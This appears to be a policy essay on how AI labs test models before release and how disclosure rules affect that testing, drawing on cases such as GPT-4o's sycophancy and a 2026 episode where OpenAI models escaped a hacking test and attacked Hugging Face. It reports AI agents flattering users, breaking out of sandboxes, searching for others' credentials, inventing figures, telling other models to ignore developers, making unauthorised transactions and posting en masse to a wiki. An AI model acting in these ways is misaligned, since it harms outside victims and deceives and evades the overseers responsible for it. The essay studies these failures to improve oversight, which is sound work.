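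The A/B test was badly suited to catching this failure. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards the model received in training, and it thinks this weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. The A/B test also used this kind of rating as one of its measures, and a model trained to win approval will usually do well in a test that measures approval. Averages can also hide rare harms. If users prefer the new version in 6,000 of 10,000 trial conversations, the result clearly favors the update even if the model encourages something dangerous in ten of the 10,000.

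Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the experts. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is more sympathetic, estimating that a lab has on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release and noting that models often seem weird in ways that are hard to pin down. A tester's unease is useful only if the lab knows roughly how often that tester is right, so OpenAI would have needed to keep a record of such objections to know how much weight to give this one.

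By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the update was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised in general terms to expand its evaluations. In a longer account on 2 May, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a score. Until then, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

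OpenAI kept at least part of this promise. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, includes a section on sycophancy. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements of actual use, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Later that month, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had complained that it was too formal, and announced that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. Like the April update that had gone wrong, this was a small change to the model's personality, but this time OpenAI tested for sycophancy. It published the conclusion without the scores, and the GPT-5 card does not specify a score that would have stopped the release.

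Sycophancy was a known problem before April 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had reported it in five AI assistants a year and a half earlier, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. It took a week of public embarrassment for OpenAI to add a sycophancy test to its release process. Publicity mainly gave the company a stronger reason to act on what it could already have known.

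### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never intended to release one of them.

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article republished by Business Standard, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several other warning signs that staff saw before the attack.

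| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warned executives about poor monitoring | Executives replied that tests had to move quickly to keep releases on time |
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
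| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them | Hugging Face contained the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still did not know whose agents they were | It published an account of the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it to Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

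The emails come from a newspaper report, and the exact measures the two employees wanted are not public. But other evidence supports their complaint. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an unnamed OpenAI employee said the company carefully monitored the coding agents its employees used, while models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default. OpenAI has since concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

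*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman said the company takes every safety report seriously and acts at once on vulnerabilities that outside researchers submit, but recognises that it needs to improve faster. Researchers who had found ways to read employees' internal messages and users' chat logs told the Times that the company had at first disregarded them.

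Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days before OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity, and had also reported the attack to the police. The public therefore already knew about the attack by the time OpenAI understood its own role in it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it would have left Hugging Face to look for the culprit. Booth notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish.

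Pressure for details continued. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding a fuller account and that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI issued seven bullet points alongside it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had already promised the technical report that came later, so outside pressure may have affected its length and timing more than whether OpenAI published it.

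OpenAI tightened its controls after publication, but publicity may not be the reason. Before publication, staff warnings and three sets of alerts led to one narrow repair. Afterwards, in its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) accepted slower research in return for stricter controls. It then extended monitoring to evaluations and training runs. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the default that let the test continue on 27 June.

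But other things had changed besides publicity. Another company had suffered a break-in, held the evidence and gone to the police. OpenAI might have done the same things after a private call from Hugging Face. The case better supports the claim that internal warnings were too weak to change testing than the claim that press coverage was necessary.

In the economic models of testing, a company repairs any flaw its own staff find before release, so more in-house effort always makes the product safer. At OpenAI, insiders had noticed something wrong with GPT-4o and with the monitoring of tests, but in both cases managers went ahead. Hiring more testers would have achieved little if their findings had met the same response.

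Staff also have to be willing to raise problems. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three people dismissed in early October believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. If the three are right, other staff may now be slower to speak up, and the company will depend more on outsiders to report problems its own staff have already seen.

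### The tests that followed

OpenAI turned the incident into several tests and ran them on GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. One test used some of the hardest tasks from the hacking benchmark involved in the attack, with a second copy of the answer placed in a nearby part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra made none. OpenAI had not created training exercises to match the test, although its training generally penalises cheating and unauthorised actions.

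Another test gave each model a simulated message board that resembled the one the agents had improvised and was filled with instructions to misbehave. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

UK AISI ran a different test on the same model, simulating a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It recorded whether Astra attacked anything outside the exercise. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to slip malicious code into somebody else's open-source project. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

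Astra passed every run of OpenAI's decoy test but failed about one in eight runs of UK AISI's test for much the same fault. The decoy test was narrow, with only two planted targets. UK AISI's result is also limited because Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's behaviour.

OpenAI published UK AISI's result and released Astra. Three weeks later, it halted the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the new model was worse than its predecessor at reporting its actions honestly and at asking permission before continuing a task. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar".

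This is the best evidence that an exposed failure can eventually lead to a test that stops a release. In May 2025, after the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Seventeen months later, it gave up a planned launch partly because of deception, which Zeff calls rare for a major developer. But the promise may not have been the reason. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it gave up the launch. OpenAI therefore had more to gain than usual from being seen to hold back.

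The two decisions also suggest that OpenAI judges a model partly by comparison with the last one. It released Astra, which improved on Sol, despite UK AISI's result, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had got worse. If OpenAI does decide this way, a serious failure can persist through many releases as long as each model fails a little less often than the one before. OpenAI has not published the scores that led to the second decision, so outsiders can't check this.

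### Do labs only test for the last scandal?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that disclosure distorts testing, because labs write narrow tests for whatever embarrassed them most recently and neglect failures that never make the news. The early response to the trouble in OpenAI's test environment shows how narrow a fix can be. On 5 and 6 July, responders removed the shared password and blocked the flaw that agents had used to take over the internal service. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the same service and soon found another unknown flaw that let them get around OpenAI's controls.

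Something similar may have happened with Astra. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra received fewer misconduct flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The agents had used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face, so a model that leaves a decoy alone can still have a habit that contributed to the original attack.

Labs can also take longer to add related tests than to add a test for the failure that made headlines. In May 2025, OpenAI promised sycophancy tests and mentioned its research on emotional reliance in the same post. In October, it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. By then, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company. Astra's tests on these subjects use simulated users who respond to what the model says,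 and a grader checks every reply. This approach is much broader than testing whether the model flatters people.

The range of tests in the Astra card is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and ran them without their usual instructions to ask before acting.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
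|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Security weakened | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Message sent without authorisation | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Data leaked | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |

Users complained that Sol deleted their files in July. A lab that tested only for that failure would have missed that Sol made unauthorised transactions 13 times as often, although these rates partly reflect how many traps the testers set for each failure. OpenAI also tests for factual mistakes that individual users flag, few of which could make the news.

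How much tests for past scandals reduce other testing depends on how much of testers' time they take. Suppose a lab has 1,000 hours of testers' time for each release, and ten past scandals have each led to a test that takes 40 hours to run by hand. The lab has 600 hours left to look for new failures. If it automates those tests and someone spends two hours reading each set of results, it has 980. Automated regression tests take so little of testers' time that a lab has little excuse for dropping them or for letting them replace the search for unfamiliar failures. OpenAI has promised audits aimed at unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, but outsiders would find it harder to check that promise than a score on a named test.

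Old tests also become less reliable. A detailed public account of an incident can end up in later models' training data, and a model trained on accounts of the Hugging Face attack may recognise a test based on it. Astra's written reasoning in the decoy test often addressed whether the task was deliberately impossible. Labs could reduce this problem by changing the setting and keeping the details private, but outsiders would then know less about what the test measures.

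UK AISI's test of Astra suggests how a failure at one company can improve testing at another. The institute based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. One such attack was part of the institute's own accident in the summer, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions. An outside tester with access to several labs' models can use the same test on each of them without waiting for every company to have a public failure. Amazon and Kairos, by contrast, apparently gained little from an audit that named their competitors.

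## Which rules keep outside disclosure from replacing a lab's own testing?

Rules that make labs disclose failures can discourage them from looking for any. A lab that looks hard for failures and reports them honestly gives evidence to its critics, to regulators and to people who want to sue it, and it would have less to report if it looked less hard.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on internal deployments that pressure to publish details of internal governance could lead a lab to avoid examining its own practices too closely. The same could happen with testing before release. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. A $100,000 test would find it, and the lab could remove it before release. If the lab skips the test, outsiders have a 50% chance of exposing any flaw later, and exposure would cost the lab $10 million.

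| Situation | Expected cost if the lab tests | Expected cost if it skips the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to publish | $0.1 million | $1.0 million | Test |
| Lab must publish any flaw it finds, which costs it $5 million | $1.1 million | $1.0 million | Skip |
| Same duty, but outsiders expose 90% of missed flaws | $1.1 million | $1.8 million | Test |
| Lab reports the flaw in confidence, which costs it $1 million | $0.3 million | $1.0 million | Test |
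| Lab must publish, and pays a $2 million fine if it skips the test | $1.1 million | $3.0 million | Test |

The $5 million represents the cost of lawsuits, official inquiries and bad press that may follow publication even though the lab has fixed the flaw. With that cost, the lab is slightly better off not knowing about the flaw. Confidential reporting makes testing worthwhile again by reducing the cost of reporting what the lab finds, and a fine does so by making it more expensive not to know. When outsiders search more actively, the effect is similar to a fine, because a lab gains little from not knowing about a flaw that someone else will probably find.

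### Four labs and one faulty test

In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems during hacking tests run by the company Irregular. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had left the test systems connected to the internet while the models' instructions described a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the labs in late July and later confirmed that all the breaches were part of the same issue. The labs announced them separately over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in mid-September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems.

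The end of July was seven weeks before Google's announcement, so at least one lab must have published within days of hearing from Irregular. The others may have needed longer to identify the victims and warn them. But a lab also had a reason to wait, because readers could not yet know that three competitors had the same problem, and whoever published first looked like the only company that had lost control of its model. Constantin points out that separate announcements made one supplier's mistake look like four independent breakouts.

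A joint announcement would have removed the disadvantage of going first. The central body that Longpre and Appel want for passing on flaw reports could have arranged one and warned Irregular's other customers. That would have improved reporting but not made anyone test more. The breaches happened because the labs were testing, so a lab that had never commissioned a hacking test would have had no such breach to announce.

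### OpenAI's six incidents

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported another incident that OpenAI had not announced, in which the company's agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

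The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it saw the posts as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, so it did not handle them as a security incident. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

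OpenAI published its promised rules on 16 September, along with reports of six more incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI found 27 summaries of an unreleased model's work in which the model had included instructions to ignore the developer's messages. Another model searched public code for other people's access keys, then invented a company's earnings when it could not find them. Agents working together uploaded a workbook to a public website although their instructions limited them to local files.

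OpenAI says in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it had observed the six behaviours in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both accounts are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that one.

Under the new rules, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, will take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them.

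These deadlines speed up reporting, but they do not require OpenAI to fix anything by a given date or run any test. They are voluntary, so the company can change them. They are also weakest for incidents like the breaches in Irregular's tests, in which outsiders had been harmed and most needed to know. OpenAI can issue an early notice in such cases but does not have to.

Still, less than two weeks after outsiders exposed a failure that OpenAI had kept quiet, the company committed to publishing failures that no outsider knew about. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards.

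### Regulators want the records

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. On 26 October it told Anthropic executives to testify, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic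 over rogue AI safety incidents*.

A lab that keeps detailed records of its failures has more to hand over in a case like this. It may also have to hand over work by outside experts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the Capital One data breach, after which a federal court ordered the bank to produce a report it had commissioned from a security consultant.

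The FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices partly counteracts a lab's incentive not to look for failures. A lab that advertises a product as safe without testing it may be deceiving its customers, so having no test records is not a good defence. But a cautious lawyer might advise the lab to make weaker safety claims instead of testing.

The evidence does not show that the FTC singled out these two labs for being candid, and there is no evidence that either tested less afterwards. Google and Meta had disclosed breaches from the same Irregular tests, and by late October the agency had not confirmed sending either of them a demand. OpenAI's models had also attacked Hugging Face, and the FTC said it would send demands to more organisations.

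### Safe harbour protects the people who look

Safe harbour removes the risk that a company will sue or ban outsiders for testing in good faith. This risk exists even inside a bounty programme. In 2017 the drone maker DJI threatened legal action against a hacker who was trying to report a vulnerability through DJI's bounty programme.

Zhou and Hui analyse when a company benefits from offering this protection. Suppose a hacker could earn $150,000 by misusing a flaw but considers the legal risk equivalent to losing $30,000. If the company promises not to sue hackers who report flaws, while those who misuse them still face prosecution, a bounty of a little over $120,000 is enough to persuade this hacker to report the flaw. If the promise also protects attackers, the company has to offer $150,000 and will face more attackers. Zhou and Hui find that a badly drafted safe harbour can leave a company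 worse off than having none, unless its own testers are much less efficient than hackers.

Companies can reduce this problem. Meta's bounty terms warn that researchers who access other people's data may lose the protection. Amazon requires bounty hunters to register accounts and identify themselves in the traffic they send, so it can tell them from strangers. An AI lab could likewise give researchers special accounts for testing dangerous requests, since a researcher and a would-be poisoner may type the same words. But registration would deter people who want to remain anonymous.

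Safe harbour affects how much outsiders search for flaws and perhaps, because more reports arrive, how much the lab repairs. It does not require the lab to test. Its effect on the lab's own testing depends on what researchers may do with their findings. If it covers only private reports, the lab learns of more flaws with little effort and, in the simplified race between a firm and outsiders, may have less reason to look for them itself. If it also protects publication after a deadline, each flaw the lab misses is more likely to embarrass it. A safe harbour meant to strengthen the lab's testing should therefore protect publication as well as the search for flaws.

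### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators access to a lab's systems, staff and records similar to an employee's, usually in the lab's offices. Anthropic hosted the first in March 2026, when METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR found, for example, that changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. According to Charnock and colleagues, someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have struggled to notice this problem.

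In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits when they had more questions. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work. Since then, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised them ongoing access.

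The evaluators could publish nothing, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report. Secrecy makes labs more willing to take part and to show evaluators their problems, but it also removes public pressure to fix them. A bare statement could mislead readers into thinking the lab passed. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, from which the lab could remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing.

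Evaluators could show a lab their findings first and give it a fixed time to make repairs before they publish, much as in coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities. The deadline matters more than the initial secrecy, because a lab that can postpone publication indefinitely, or cancel it through an exit clause, has little to fear from a bad result.

If assessments stay voluntary, labs may invite evaluators mainly when they expect a good report, and careful labs will take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid. Other industries deal with this by making inspection compulsory. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

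Embedded assessments may affect testing before release only indirectly. Charnock and colleagues focus on how labs monitor and restrict the models they use internally, and on how alignment changes during training. They leave out the usual tests of a finished model because outsiders can run those without working in the lab's offices. They also acknowledge that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from pre-deployment evaluations to embedded teams. Embedded assessments could therefore reduce the amount of outside testing done before release.

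Embedded evaluators could still supply information that outsiders lack, such as how many hours the lab's staff spent on each risk, which tests they skipped and whether a bad result delayed the launch. To protect in-house effort, the evaluators would have to check the lab's tests without taking them over. Otherwise, the lab could rely on them to do the testing its own staff should do.

### Deadlines start when someone notices

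Several governments now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's rules come from the AI Act and a code of practice that labs can sign to show they comply with the Act.

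| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own rules | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The state |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

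The government deadlines are mostly shorter than OpenAI's, but they cover fewer cases, and the reports do not automatically become public. The Next Web notes that the posts on the German wiki fit none of the EU code's categories neatly, because they caused neither a serious security breach nor serious harm. Incidents like this may be a lab's most useful warnings, since it can still act on them before anyone gets hurt.

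Under the EU code, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the lab becomes aware of it. A lab has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so one that heard from Irregular in late July about a breach in May could have met the deadline by reporting it in early August, even though it had failed to notice the breach for two months. This kind of deadline encourages labs to report quickly once they discover an incident but gives them no reason to look for incidents, and a lab with weak monitoring will have fewer deadlines to meet.

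Regulators could avoid this by asking when a competent lab would have noticed the incident. They would then need to define competent monitoring, so the rule would cover in-house effort as well as reporting.

Most of these deadlines also leave repair to the lab. A US government group called the Super Intelligence Force announced a possible exception in early October 2026, an order that Curi describes as an industry-wide mandate to notify the authorities and remedy incidents immediately. It is the only one of these measures aimed directly at repair, but "immediately" is hard to apply to an AI model because a lab can switch off an agent much faster than it can retrain one.

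### Which laws require a lab to test?

The American state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires developers to follow their plans and to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York requires similar summaries, submitted in confidence. So a lab has to do some assessment, but it largely decides which tests to run. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 does not directly require testing by outsiders.

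Regulators can compare a lab's published plans with what it later does. A lab that promises 1,000 hours of testing and does 300 has broken its promise, but a lab that promises only "appropriate testing" could do 300 hours without breaking its word. The law may therefore encourage labs both to keep their promises and to make them vaguer.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The text that Charnock and colleagues quote calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", so an auditor can catch a lab that skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The audit is much less useful if the lab promised little, and the law does not tell the auditor to test the models again.

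Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions. The code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025.

| Measure | What it mainly affects | Does it require the lab to test? |
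|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Outside searching | No |
| Embedded assessment | Outside checks on the lab's internal practices | No |
| OpenAI's disclosure rules | Reporting | No |
| US federal mandate | Reporting and repair | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Reporting | Indirectly, through the lab's own framework |
| SB 315 | Reporting, and whether the lab keeps its promises | Indirectly, with an annual audit from 2028 |
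| EU AI Act and code of practice | Testing and reporting | Yes |

Even a duty to test can have little effect if nobody enforces the details. Almost all the published access times for outside testers are shorter than the 20 business days in the EU code. Since the AI Act doesn't set a minimum for staff or hours, a lab could reduce its in-house effort considerably and still say that it had evaluated the model.

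The European duty to test and the Illinois audit would work better together than separately. Auditors could check the lab against a requirement it did not write for itself, and regulators could learn from the audit whether the lab did the required testing.

### Fines for some flaws, subsidies for others

Zhou and Hui prefer penalties for firms that are good at finding their own flaws and subsidised bounties for the rest. In AI, it is more useful to apply this distinction to types of flaw than to labs, because the same lab can be good at finding one type and bad at finding another.

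It makes sense to penalize labs for harm from agents that steal access keys or hide mistakes, because labs hold the logs that would reveal this behavior. If nobody at a lab speaks a particular language, a government could pay doctors who do to look for bad medical advice in it, much as the EU has sponsored bug bounties for some open-source software since 2017. The government would also have to persuade labs to accept the doctors' reports, because few AI bounty policies cover a model's false statements.

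The theory fits AI labs imperfectly because it assumes a firm bears the whole loss from a breach. When users bear most of the loss, a lab has less reason to search for flaws. Penalties that make the lab bear more of it may therefore be worthwhile even for some flaws the lab is not especially good at finding.

The penalty also has to be for the right thing. In the model, the firm pays when someone misuses the flaw, whereas the American state laws mainly penalise labs for breaking rules on frameworks and reports. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in more than $500 million. If honest publication would cost a lab $5 million, a $1 million fine for silence would not by itself persuade it to publish. A larger fine for hiding known flaws would encourage labs to report them but not to look for them, because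 a lab can't hide a flaw it never found.

Fining a lab for the harm a flaw causes, whether or not the lab knew about the flaw, gives it a reason to look for flaws. Regulators could then reduce the fine for a lab that had found, reported and begun to repair the flaw before anyone forced it to. This would make reporting a flaw less expensive, while a lab that didn't know about the flaw would still pay the full fine.

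Regulators should be more careful about reducing fines merely because a lab has a bounty program. Zhou and Hui report that companies with bounties can receive lower fines for data breaches under European privacy law, and warn that leniency towards companies with capable security teams may do harm. Such a discount would reward a lab for inviting outsiders to look for failures while weakening the penalty that encourages its own staff to look for them.

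### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Labs can object that all this takes engineers away from safety work. Embedded evaluators need vetting, company computers and staff to answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of written disclosures to come at the start, since labs can reuse the system cards and risk assessments they already produce. A serious failure is also expensive. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

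The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to address. Standard contracts can save evaluators time, but they don't increase the number of people who can investigate a lab's training systems. If governments suddenly required continuous assessments at every large lab, the labs would probably get inexperienced evaluators or fewer tests of new models. Illinois's delay until 2028 at least gives auditors time to hire and train staff.

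Labs have stronger reasons to withhold some details than others. A description of how a lab trains its model to behave well will seldom help an attacker, but a detailed account of its monitors might. Revealing a large shift of computing power to internal research could also prompt rivals to speed up. Labs could show such details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. Evaluators might take what they learn to a competitor, but so might the lab's own employees, and a contract can require evaluators to wait before working for one. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

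Confidentiality also has a drawback, because readers may not know what a lab removed. In a report on risks at four labs, METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. This modest protection would let readers tell whether a redaction hides a result or only a detail such as a password.

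The last objection is that labs will learn to pass inspections without becoming safer. If inspections follow a fixed schedule, staff can tidy their records before the evaluators arrive. A lab can also do no more than the required disclosures, or defend a weak practice by pointing to a competitor's worse one. Charnock and colleagues' earlier paper cites research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, but the improvement may last only until the auditor leaves.

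Surprise visits, which inspectors already make to food businesses and drug factories, would help, although a lab might have to find staff at short notice or even interrupt a large training run. A required number of testing hours would be easier to check, but the lab could fill those hours with easy tests. An auditor could get around this by giving the lab's testers a model with a known fault and seeing whether they find it. Anthropic's experience with a model it called Hacker-Opus suggests this would be worth doing. The model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face, yet Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it.
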